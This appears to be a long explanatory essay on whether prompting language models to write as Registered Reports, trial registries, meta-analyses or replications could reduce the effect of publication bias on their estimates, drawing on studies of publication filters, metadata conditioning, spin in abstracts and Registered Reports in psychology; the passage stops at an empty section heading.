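# Prompting language models to write as registered reports, trial registries, meta-analyses and replications

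## Publication bias and what a prompt asks a text predictor to do

Publication bias is the tendency for studies with positive or statistically significant results to be published, or published prominently, more often than other studies. By convention, a result is significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time when the intervention has no effect. Researchers leave disappointing results unpublished and journals prefer exciting ones, so the published record is more positive than the full set of experiments.

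Large language models learn from that record. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which words come next, and the journal literature is part of the text. Asked how well a therapy works, such a model may answer with the size of effect that tends to get published, which is larger than the size that exists. One possible remedy needs no retraining: prompt the model to write in a genre where results pass through a weaker filter. Candidates include:

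- Registered Reports, articles that a journal accepts on their question and methods before the results exist;
- entries in trial registries, public databases of planned and completed trials such as ClinicalTrials.gov;
- bias-corrected meta-analyses, which pool many studies and adjust for results thought to be missing or inflated;
- replications, which repeat an earlier study to see whether its result recurs;
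- critical commentary on published findings.

Whether this gives more reliable estimates depends on how the filter works and on what a prompt does to a system that predicts text.

### The filter

Some of the best evidence on publication bias comes from Franco and colleagues, who in 2014 traced what became of a set of social science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. The publication rate was 40 percentage points higher for strong results than for null ones, and the share that researchers wrote up at all was 60 points higher (Chauhan 2026, *Dead Science Walking*). Researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results (Lee 2026, *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*), which means that much of the loss happens before an editor sees a manuscript.

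In *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, Andrews and Kasy (2017) found a way to measure the publication filter from replications. Suppose a second team repeats a study exactly, on a new sample from the same population. Without selection, both estimates are draws from the same distribution, so a large original followed by a small replication should be as common as the reverse. Any imbalance must come from selection on the original. Using replication projects in experimental economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones. The ratio was about 3 for studies finding that minimum wages reduce employment. For studies of deworming and children's weight, the estimate suggested a preference for non-significant results, but it was too imprecise to rule out no selection. The filter therefore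 differs between literatures, and the remedy relies on it differing between genres too.

Medical papers also show a sign of publication bias. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) plotted more than a million z-values from medical papers. A z-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and one beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. The plot has a striking dip between -2 and 2. They then collected 732 z-values from preliminary analyses in 51 articles, before researchers had picked out the significant results. The dip disappears in this sample, and small values are the most common.

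Effect size and power are needed to say how much damage this does. Effect size is how much an intervention changes an outcome; the standardised version, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the outcome's standard deviation. Power is the chance that a study returns a significant result when the effect is real. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, analysed 26,841 statistical records from psychology and cognitive neuroscience papers and estimated median power at 0.12 for small effects, 0.44 for medium and 0.73 for large. The median reported d was 0.93 among significant results and 0.24 among the rest. Part of that gap reflects real differences in effect size, since larger effects reach significance more often. But when power is low, a study of a modest effect can reach significance only by overestimating it.

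### What a prompt conditions on

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examined how people could safely get research help from very capable language models. Their account of prompting also applies to questions about therapies. They treat a language model as a predictor, a system that estimates which text comes next given the text so far. More precisely, the model predicts the output of a data collection process in which people write about some of what happens in the world, some of that writing reaches the internet, and developers scrape and filter it into a training set. Hubinger and colleagues compare this process to a camera, which in their terms includes publication bias.

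An earlier thought experiment about a diamond in a vault illustrates a limit of prompting. A system that predicts camera footage can forecast whether the camera will show the diamond. It cannot be asked directly whether the diamond is there, because a thief might have put a picture of it in front of the lens. Similarly, prompting a text predictor conditions it, which means restricting its output to continuations of a given text. The condition is always that someone observed the text, not that its claims are true. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "observation conditional".

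If a prompt begins with "this is a Registered Report", the predictor continues it the way documents that begin with those words tend to continue. Many of those documents are Registered Reports, but others could be templates, student exercises, or ordinary papers whose authors used the label loosely. Including the label in a prompt doesn't mean that a journal accepted the protocol in advance. The statement "the following estimate is free of publication bias" would be an even weaker cue, since any author can type it.

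In a small demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues changed the kind of document a model wrote by adding three words to its prompt. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote that no single solution exists. With "ARC Technical Report" added in front (ARC is an AI safety research group), it wrote a report announcing a full solution. Hubinger and colleagues could not tell whether this report was the model's best attempt at a solution or only an article claiming to have one. A prompt for a Registered Report raises the same doubt, because a small estimate in the output may reflect what such studies found or only how such studies are usually written.

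They suggest fixing this by conditioning on more observations, preferably ones that are hard to fake. If training documents include their web address and date, the prompt can include them too. For a Registered Report, that might mean the journal's page, the date of acceptance and a link to the protocol. This metadata is still only an observation and could be mislabelled, but each added detail reduces the kinds of document that fit the prompt.

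Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give a more formal version of this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They argue that a model learns to infer a hidden "concept" that runs through a whole document, and that a prompt works by changing how probable each concept is. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) writes the model's prediction as an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. If genre is such a concept, a prompt that leaves the genre uncertain yields a blend of genres. Xie and colleagues tested their theory on a small synthetic dataset, a very different setting from asking a commercial chatbot about depression. Such chatbots are also trained further after the prediction stage, and Hubinger and colleagues are themselves unsure how well the predictor view describes models trained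 on human feedback. The discussion below therefore describes an ideal predictor.

### The formula

Let q be the question, g the genre, θ (theta) the true effect and e the estimate that the predictor writes down. Then

p(e | q, g) ∝ w_g(e) × ∫ p(e | θ) p(θ | q, g) dθ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The term p(θ | q, g) is the distribution of true effects among all the studies of this question that researchers run for the genre, including those whose results never get into it. The term p(e | θ) describes ordinary sampling error, where a study of a true effect θ returns some estimate e near it. The integral adds up the estimates from all possible true effects. The filter w_g(e) is the relative chance that a result of size e gets into the genre.

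This is Andrews and Kasy's model of a published literature, with a text predictor added at the end. The model's filter is a weight function over results, which statisticians also use to correct meta-analyses, as in *Selection models with monotone weight functions in meta analysis* (2011). Andrews and Kasy let both the filter and the spread of true effects vary with a study's topic or design, and genre can be treated the same way. The filter also covers some ways researchers manipulate their own results, such as running several independent analyses and submitting the significant ones. Other kinds of manipulation need a filter that depends on the true effect as well as the estimate.

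A better genre flattens w_g. If the filter is perfectly flat, every result gets in at the same rate and the first term drops out. But changing the genre also changes p(θ | q, g), because different kinds of study attract different questions. Researchers may save Registered Reports for claims they doubt, and replicators may choose famous findings that look shaky. Publishing results fairly can't remove this difference in the questions studied. *Overcoming the phenomenological Perpetuum mobile in clinical cognitive neuroscience* argues that neither preregistration (a dated public record of a study's hypotheses and methods, made before the results are known) nor Registered Reports change a field's base rate, the share of its hypotheses that are true. *The quest for an optimal alpha* infers from replication rates that this share is about 10% in a broad area of experimental psychology, and suggests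 that it may be much higher where researchers already understand the mechanism they are testing.

Chauhan measures the tilt of a literature with a "null result gap", the share of its hypotheses that it presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, the gap is 0.92 - 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan offers this figure as an order of magnitude and acknowledges that it leaves aside what produces the gap, but the cause matters for prompting. If the gap comes from suppressed null results, prompting for a genre that publishes results regardless of outcome helps. If it comes from a field testing mostly false hypotheses, moving the predictor into another genre may just change which hypotheses are tested.

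### A worked example

If an intervention has a true effect of d = 0.4 and a study has 25 people in each group, the standard error of the estimate is about √(2/25), or 0.28. A significant estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means at least about 0.55 in either direction. Any significant estimate from this study will therefore miss the true effect by at least 0.15.

With SNR for the true effect divided by its standard error (here 1.41) and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, van Zwet and Cator give the power as

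Φ(SNR - 1.96) + 1 - Φ(SNR + 1.96)

which comes to about 29%. (An exact t test, which also has to estimate the standard deviation, gives about 28%.) Their formula for the size of the average significant estimate gives 0.73, or 1.8 times the truth. Nearby cases agree. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) finds an exaggeration of 1.58 times at 40% power, and *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) finds 2.9 times at 13%, the median power in its randomised trials.

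A predictor that has learned a genre of only significant results will therefore return an average of 0.73, while one conditioned on an unfiltered genre will return an average of 0.4. A single continuation imitates a single study, and 95% of unfiltered studies of this size give results between -0.15 and 0.95, so anyone using the method would have to sample many continuations and average them, or ask for a pooled estimate.

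Every study so far has concerned a real effect. Now suppose that half the hypotheses researchers test, before any filtering, are false, with a true effect of zero, and that nothing in the prompt indicates whether the hypothesis in question is one of them. The table gives the average estimate under four filters, counting effects in the wrong direction as negative.

| How often non-significant results get in, relative to significant ones | All effects real (d = 0.4) | Half the hypotheses false |
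|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| One-thirtieth as often | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| One-tenth as often | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Equally often | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The first column supports the remedy, but the second complicates the case. If the effect is real, the unfiltered genre's figure of 0.20 is half the true value, and a genre that favours significant results ten to one comes closer, at 0.46. The filter's upward error happens to offset the downward error from the false hypotheses, which is luck and shouldn't be relied on. Still, a lower number from a cleaner genre is not necessarily more accurate.

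The 0.20 is the correct average over a mix of questions, but the person asking wanted to know about only one of them. Adding details to the prompt, such as what earlier replications found, what the mechanism is, and how strong the dose was, can narrow the mix. This sharpens p(θ | q, g) in the formula, provided that the predictor has learned how such details relate to results.

### When the remedy can work

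The remedy can work only if the genre is less biased than whatever the model would otherwise draw on. In psychology, positive results are about half as common in Registered Reports as in ordinary articles. This may be because Registered Reports are selected less for positive results or because they test more doubtful hypotheses, and only the first would be a gain in accuracy. Nor has anyone shown how much of the literature's bias carries over into a model's default answer. Lee argues that models inherit the bias but says the claim still needs an experiment. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) offers suggestive evidence. It describes a comparison covering 156 published experiments, in which language models playing the participants produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Publication bias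 would explain that, but so would simulated people who behave too much alike.

The model must also have learned what results the genre reports, not only its style. A model that has learned only that Registered Reports tend to give small effects will predict small effects for every question, whether or not the effect is real. This could still reduce its average error, as one would expect from van Zwet and Cator's work on shrinkage (pulling estimates towards zero by a calculated amount), but so could multiplying every published effect by some fraction. To improve on that, the prompt has to lower the estimates for false hypotheses more than the estimates for true ones.

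The genre must also cover questions similar to the one asked. If the subcorpus, the part of the training text that belongs to the genre, contains nothing on the intervention, the predictor will still produce a fluent document. Its estimate will then have to come from the genre's other questions or from the ordinary literature on this one. An estimate from the ordinary literature keeps the original bias but looks more trustworthy because of its heading.

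## Whether models tie content to source and wording

A genre prompt can improve an estimate only if the model has learned what documents of that genre report, as well as how they sound. Some researchers have tested a similar link between source and content by naming a website in the prompt and checking whether the model's answers change. Others have shown models the same trial in two wordings and compared the verdicts. Changing the named source or the wording can alter what a model asserts, but naming a source has much less effect on a model not specially trained to use source names.

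### Source labels in training

For *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained an early model with a "control code", such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews, in front of every stretch of training text. For some of the data they also added the web address. Users could then choose the code for the text they wanted. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a weeping spider under the code Horror, and a satisfied customer's four-star review under the code Reviews. Keskar and colleagues describe most of their codes as setting the overall style. These samples can't show an effect beyond style, because a horror story and a product review don't answer the same question.

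Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used questions that have right answers. Their method, Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), works like this:

1. For the first 90% of training, a line above each document gives the domain name of the website it came from. Training penalises the model only for mispredicting the document, so it learns to use the name without having to produce it.
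2. For the last 10%, the "cooldown", the names disappear and the model trains on plain documents. This stage matters because a model trained only on labelled text copes badly without labels. Its average score on ten tests was 50.3, against 55.7 for ordinary training.
3. Anyone using the finished model can put a domain name in front of a question or leave it out.

Gao and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and tested them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, on subjects such as school science, everyday reasoning and popular misconceptions. MeCo helped at every size. With MeCo, the 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7, a point above ordinary training, which needed 50% more text to match it. Compared with ordinary training, scores were 5.2 points higher on a science test called OpenBookQA but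 0.9 to 1.6 points lower on three tests of everyday reasoning. Each figure comes from a single training run, although Gao and colleagues argue that results would vary little between runs.

One experiment is more relevant to the remedy than the faster training is. It changed only the domain name in front of the question, using that of either 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, or Fact Monster, a trivia site. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model.

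| Site named in the prompt | ARC-Easy (science) | ARC-Challenge (harder science) | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The scores for the two sites differ by 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA. The questions and answer options were identical, so the name changed which answers the model chose. This is the best evidence here that a source label can affect content.

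MeCo, however, was trained to use such labels. When Gao and colleagues wrote a suitable domain name for each of the ten tests, including some for sites that don't exist, MeCo's average score rose by 0.5 points and the ordinary model's by only 0.1. Tone was easier to change, as starting from Wikipedia's domain name made freely generated text less toxic in both models, and more so in MeCo's. A genre prompt may likewise change an ordinary model's manner more than its answers.

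Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, had already tried naming sources in plain English with models trained by others, including ChatGPT. They added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and measured what share of each response's 25-character sequences also appeared in Wikipedia. Across models, their best instruction raised this overlap by 5% to 105%. Instructions to avoid Wikipedia, or to use another source, left it unchanged or lowered it.

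Accuracy changed less, and sometimes fell. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised ChatGPT's share of correct answers from 32.9% to 34.8%. Telling the model that a direct quote from Wikipedia would follow also increased the overlap slightly, but lowered the share of correct answers to 27.6%. A prompt can therefore make a model sound more like a reliable source while making its answers less accurate, which is the risk with a Registered Report prompt.

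### How specific a label has to be

Gao and colleagues found that the wording of a label does not contribute to faster training. When they replaced each domain name with a random string, the average score was still 56.7. The benefit came from always attaching the same string to the same group of documents. Shortening the names to endings such as "org", which many sites share, lowered the score to 56.2.

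The remedy needs to separate Registered Reports from ordinary articles, but a journal that publishes both has one domain name, so a MeCo label would be the same for both. ClinicalTrials.gov has its own domain and would be easier to single out. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a large open model, describes training with labels for content type, language, domain and source, so developers now use the method beyond small experiments. But its examples of content type are code, book, paper and web, and the label "paper" would cover both Registered Reports and ordinary articles.

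In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) also found that the detail in a label matters. They labelled web documents with an automatic score for educational quality. Scores to one decimal place sped up training about as much as full web addresses did, but the same scores rounded to three levels made no difference. Combining the fine scores with addresses helped early in training, but the advantage faded. So a precise genre label should work better than a vague one, but adding more labels may not help.

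In an earlier comparison, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) could not reproduce MeCo's advantage with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their version scored 46.7 on average, the same as ordinary training. They suggest that different data, models or testing software could explain this. Their own variant mixes labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training. With full web addresses as labels, it did better only when the prompt included five worked examples, scoring 47.8. Without examples it scored 46.9, against 46.7 for ordinary training.

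They also tried labels for a document's topic and format. Format is the closest of these labels to genre. The topic-and-format labels did not speed up training, but putting a suitable one in the prompt raised the finished model's average on general knowledge tests from 46.7 to 47.5. The gain is small, but it shows a format-like label affecting answers.

A user could try to strengthen the effect by exaggerating it. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compute the model's score for each possible next word with the label and without it, then combine them as

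score = score without label + γ × (score with label - score without label)

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary prediction given the label, and a larger γ pushes the text further towards the label. They warn that the resulting probabilities no longer represent the model's uncertainty faithfully. A γ above 1 would therefore undermine the remedy of sampling many continuations and averaging their estimates, because the average would describe an exaggerated version of the genre.

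### What the model has to infer from a prompt

An ordinary model has to infer the source from the text, and a prompt that leaves the source uncertain yields the kind of blend described earlier. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write out this blend for a training set drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. If f is the source, then

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, f) × p(f | text)

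where the sum runs over the sources. The second factor is the probability that the text so far came from source f, and a few Reddit-like sentences can raise it for Reddit. In the earlier worked example with only real effects, a model undecided at 50% each between the genre of significant results (0.73) and the unfiltered one (0.40) would give an average estimate of about 0.57. The prompt has then removed only half of the bias.

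Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, isolated this inference step with artificial languages. They generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, each defined by choosing one of two rules at each of five levels. Labels in front of half the training strings revealed the rules used at none, one, three or all five levels. Higuchi and colleagues then gave each model the opening of an unlabelled string and measured how often it completed the string grammatically.

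| Levels labelled in training | Opening of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

With short openings, the heavily labelled models failed almost completely. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same two factors. Labels make it easier to learn how strings continue under a known grammar, but they weaken the model's ability to work out which grammar a string follows. A longer opening gives the model enough evidence to make up for this. Their theory fits the finding in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that web addresses in training helped only with longer prompts, although real text is far messier than strings from 32 grammars.

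A one-line heading may therefore be too short for a genre prompt. Someone using a model trained on labels should either give the label in the form used in training, which outsiders may not know, or supply enough of the document for the model to recognise it. A full protocol with hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan would give the model much more text than "this is a Registered Report".

Length alone doesn't make a prompt good. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) looked for the best prompts for models that predict coin flips. Suppose a predictor has learned from equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The best prompt for making it behave like the 70% coin is all heads, although the intuitive choice is a typical run from that coin, with about 70% heads.

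The reason is that the prompt's job is to tell the two coins apart. After h heads and t tails, the odds that the flips came from the 20% coin are

(0.2 / 0.7)^h × (0.8 / 0.3)^t to 1

After three heads and two tails, a fairly typical run, there is still a 14% chance that the coin is the wrong one, and the predictor assigns a 63% chance to heads on the next flip. After five heads, the chance that it is the wrong coin is 0.2%, and the predicted chance of heads is almost exactly 70%.

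But this depends on the training set. If the predictor had been trained on coins of every bias equally often, five heads would make it predict heads with 86% probability, well above the target, while four heads and one tail would give 71%. So nobody can choose the best prompt from the target alone, and Wenliang and colleagues stress that users usually don't know the training mix. If the target is a 60% coin, which was not in the two-coin predictor's training set, the share of heads in the best prompt has no obvious relation to 60%.

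Pasting a typical passage from a Registered Report into the prompt is a weak cue to the genre, because much of the passage would also fit an ordinary article. A passage full of the genre's most distinctive features is a stronger cue, but some of those features also reveal the result. If the prompt includes "we found no evidence for the predicted effect", the model will probably continue with a small estimate whatever the question. A better cue would be common in Registered Reports, rare elsewhere and unrelated to the result, such as a statement that the journal accepted the protocol before data collection.

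### Rewording the same trial

Medical abstracts can be reworded while the trial they describe stays the same. "Spin" is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for instance by stressing a favourable secondary outcome when the main one showed no significant difference. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 spun abstracts of cancer trials, all with non-significant main outcomes, and versions that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. Labels such as "treatment A" replaced the treatments' names, so a model could not use prior information about the drug.

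Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated it 3.38 points higher after reading the spun version of an abstract. In the earlier study that supplied the abstracts, clinicians and cancer researchers rated it only 0.71 points higher. The bias also appeared in plain-language summaries that the models wrote from the abstracts.

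The rewrites changed which results were reported as well as how they were worded. In one pair, both versions give the same hazard ratio for time until the cancer progressed (0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14). The spun abstract calls treatment A "as effective as" its comparator, and the rewrite calls it "not more effective". The rewrite also adds death rates and another non-significant outcome that the original left out. In a second pair, on detecting precancerous changes in the cervix, the spun version reports a favourable subgroup and the rewrite gives the overall comparison. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the benefit at 7 for the spun version and 3 for the rewrite. Some of that drop is a reasonable response to better information. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of selective reporting and wording.

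Yun and colleagues reduced the average gap from 3.38 to 1.94 points by telling the models whether each abstract contained spin, and to 1.14 by asking them to check for spin before rating the benefit. In a second test on 150 abstracts from other branches of medicine, with GPT-4o writing the unspun versions, the gap started at 1.99, and telling the models about the spin worked better than asking them to look for it. These results give some support to using critical commentary as a genre, since a critic also looks for spin before reaching a verdict. But a smaller gap doesn't prove better judgement, because a model that gave every treatment the same low rating would have no gap. GPT-4o Mini's ratings for the cervical pair fell to 4 and 2 under the two-step prompt, so the unspun abstract lost a point as well.

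*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether models keep to the scope of a study's conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the quantities or the particular sample, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For a subset of medical articles that experts had also summarised, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

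One version of the prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. This made broad conclusions more likely, with odds across models 1.9 times those under a plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries had one.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
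| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Claude was the exception. So asking a model to be reliable is a poor substitute for a prompt that changes what it draws on. Still, Peters and Chin-Yee measured the form of conclusions, not the size of effects. Changing "was associated with lower mortality" to "is associated with lower mortality" broadens the claim without altering any number. The models in both their study and the spin study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

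### From text predictor to chat assistant

Both these studies mostly tested chat assistants, while the experiments with source labels mostly used base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and then, often, on human feedback. People compare answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Castillo and colleagues describe the result as an assistant built on top of a base that developers had optimised for something else.

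This weakens the predictor view in two ways. The first concerns which answers become more probable. Training on feedback usually rewards high ratings while penalising the model for drifting too far from the base model. In the ideal case the result is

p_chat(answer | prompt) ∝ p_base(answer | prompt) × exp(r / β)

where r is the rating the answer would receive and β sets how strong the penalty for drifting is. The exponential term acts like the publication filter in the earlier formula for genre, except that it selects answers by how much people like them. If two answers are equally probable under the base model and one has a rating higher by β, the assistant will give that one about 2.7 times as often. A genre prompt could remove the journals' filter and leave this one in place.

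Nobody has shown that this second filter favours large effects. Peters and Chin-Yee hypothesise that raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged ones, which would explain the broad conclusions in their study. They also raise the possibility that further training makes a model lose some of what it had learned.

The second problem is that an assistant treats the prompt as a user's request, whereas a base model given the opening of a Registered Report continues the document. When asked to write a Registered Report, the assistant produces what it was trained to give users who ask for one. That may be a good imitation of the format containing the same estimate it would have given anyway. Pasting the opening of a document into a chat window doesn't fully avoid this, since the assistant may comment on the text or edit it instead of continuing it.

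Models still behave partly as text predictors after later training. Weller and colleagues increased the overlap between ChatGPT's answers and Wikipedia's text by naming Wikipedia in the prompt, and Castillo and colleagues point to evidence that long contexts can make an assistant depart from its trained character. It is unclear how much of the link between source and content survives later training. Gao and colleagues did not study how their labels interact with it, and Wenliang and colleagues largely set it aside.

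None of these experiments varies only the genre of a prompt and scores the resulting effect estimates. The source-label studies scored quiz answers, and the medical studies gave the models an abstract or article to read. Peters and Chin-Yee proposed, but did not run, a related experiment in which a model would summarise research as a domain expert or a university press officer. The economist Eva Vivalt tried alternative forecasting prompts, a related comparison discussed later with the forecasts.

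To test this directly, researchers could ask a model to estimate the effect of the same intervention under several headings, such as "journal article", "Registered Report" and "replication study", with the rest of the prompt unchanged. They would compare the average estimates with the best evidence available, preferably from studies published after the model's training data ends, so that the model could not recall the answer. The questions would have to include real effects as well as null ones, to detect a heading that shrinks every estimate. A control prompt with only the warning "published effects are often inflated, so adjust for this" would show whether the genre has any benefit beyond that of a plain warning. Running the same tests on a base model and on the assistant made from it would show how much of any benefit remains after the later training.

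## Registered Reports in psychology

Of the genres a prompt could name, Registered Reports have the strictest rules against selecting results. The journal *Cortex* was one of the first to offer the format, in 2013, and most of the journals that have since adopted it publish psychology. Registered Reports have fewer positive results than ordinary articles, and several comparisons of the two help to show how much of the difference comes from weaker selection for positive results and how much from the questions researchers study in this format.

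### Two stages of review

A journal normally reviews a finished article. For a Registered Report, it reviews the work twice:

1. At Stage 1, before collecting data, the authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis. Reviewers can still ask for a better design. If the plan satisfies them, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish whatever the results, provided that the authors follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly.
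2. At Stage 2, the authors submit the full article with results. Reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the data. They may not reopen the argument about the question or the method. Authors can add unplanned analyses if they label them as such.

Stage 1 blocks publication bias by journals because the editor decides whether to publish a study before there is a result. Researchers also have less reason to leave a null result unpublished, since they already have a place to publish it. Both changes flatten the filter w_g in the formula for genre given earlier.

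Fixing the plan also limits what researchers can do to a result before anyone else sees it. "P-hacking" means trying several analyses and reporting one that reaches significance. "HARKing" (hypothesising after the results are known) means presenting an idea suggested by the data as a prediction made beforehand. At Stage 2, a reviewer can spot both by comparing the paper with the accepted plan. Some journals offer a variant called results-blind review, in which reviewers assess a finished study without seeing its results. This removes the journal's bias but doesn't stop researchers from p-hacking.

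### How often hypotheses succeed

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 psychology Registered Reports published by November 2018 with 152 ordinary articles. They drew the ordinary articles at random from psychology papers published from 2013 to 2018 that used the phrase "test the hypothesis" or a close variant. For the first hypothesis in each article, they recorded whether the authors claimed support, counting partial support as positive. Results were positive in 96% of ordinary articles and 44% of Registered Reports.

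Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible part of the explanation. But there are at least three other possible explanations, in which Registered Reports test different questions and publication bias need not change. Registered Reports may include more replications. Researchers may use the format to test riskier hypotheses, knowing that a null result will still be published. Or they may choose it precisely when they expect a null result.

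Replications could account for some of the gap. Some Registered Reports try to replicate a published finding, including the multi-laboratory study of ego depletion discussed later, and in large projects a little under 40% of psychology findings have replicated. If replications succeeded at that rate and all other Registered Reports succeeded as often as ordinary articles, roughly nine in ten of the 71 would have to be replications to bring the overall rate down to 44%. If half were replications, the rate would be about 67%, and something else would have to explain the other 23 points.

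Safer hypotheses can't fully explain the 96% either. If every result is published, the share of positive results can't exceed the average power, even when every hypothesis is true. Szucs and Ioannidis estimated a median power of 0.73 for large effects, so at that power ordinary articles would fall well short of 96% even if they tested only large, real effects. Counting partial support as positive weakens this argument somewhat, because a hypothesis tested in several ways has several chances to succeed.

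### A closer match

In her doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) tried to make the two groups more alike by matching each of 170 Registered Reports in psychology and related fields with two ordinary articles from the same journal, in the same issue or one close to it. Within those limits, she looked for the nearest match on topic, design and population. She rated 36% of the ordinary articles as very relevant to their matched Registered Report, 56% as somewhat relevant and 7% as somewhat irrelevant.

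O'Mahony also coded every hypothesis she could identify, not only the first. Excluding articles with no hypothesis left 140 Registered Reports and 241 ordinary articles. The table shows what share of an article's hypotheses succeeded or failed.

| Outcome | Registered Reports, mean | Ordinary articles, mean | Registered Reports, median | Ordinary articles, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
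| Fully or partly supported | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Not supported | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Her average for Registered Reports, 46%, is almost the same as the 44% that Scheel and colleagues found. For ordinary articles, she found 78% and they found 96%, so her gap is 32 points and theirs is 52. Much of the difference between the two comparisons therefore comes from how they sampled and coded ordinary articles. Authors may put their most successful hypothesis first, and the phrase "test the hypothesis" may pick out an unusual group of papers. Scheel and colleagues counted 64 different phrases that introduced hypotheses in Registered Reports.

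Publication bias of a realistic size could produce a gap this large. If Registered Reports publish everything and significance decides whether a hypothesis succeeds, then

share of positive results = T × power + (1 - T) × 0.05

where T is the share of hypotheses that are true. With 90% power, a positive rate of 44% means that about 46% of the hypotheses are true. Ordinary studies testing the same mix at 44% power, the median for medium effects in Szucs and Ioannidis, would get a significant result only 23% of the time. To raise that to O'Mahony's 78%, journals and authors would have to favour significant results by about 12 to 1. Raising it to 96% would take about 80 to 1. Andrews and Kasy's estimate of over 30 to 1 lies between these, and p-hacking would reduce the ratio needed.

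That only shows that bias could be the whole explanation. O'Mahony matched articles on topic, but two studies of the same topic can test hypotheses that differ in how likely they are to be true. She also did not match replications with replications. She says that causal claims need further research. One of her supervisors, Chris Chambers, introduced the format at *Cortex*. A better test would be to have experts rate the plausibility of hypotheses from both formats without knowing the results. Comparing Registered Reports with ordinary articles by the same authors would help to separate the effect of the format from that of the kind of researcher who uses it.

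There is some direct evidence of less manipulation in Registered Reports. In a separate sample of 12 Registered Reports and 12 ordinary articles, O'Mahony found signs of HARKing in some ordinary articles and none of the Registered Reports. She considers a replication necessary because the sample was so small.

A cleaner comparison comes from the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published an early version of the Registered Report alongside ordinary articles from the 1970s to the early 1990s. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, found that 28.4% of the tests in its ordinary articles were significant, against 8.4% in its Registered Reports. Whether a study tested extrasensory perception or moving objects by thought did not explain the difference.

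If neither phenomenon exists, every hypothesis in both groups was false, so one group's hypotheses can't have been riskier than the other's. Without bias, about 5% of results would then be significant. The rate in the Registered Reports is compatible with that (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%), but the rate in the ordinary articles, 28.4%, is far higher. Selection alone could produce that rate only if significant results were about 7.5 times as likely to be reported as non-significant ones. Here the format seems to have removed most of the bias, even though its rules were looser than today's. However, the sample was only 60 papers from one unusual journal, and parapsychologists are less likely than sceptics to accept the premise that neither phenomenon exists.

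### Preregistration without a promise to publish

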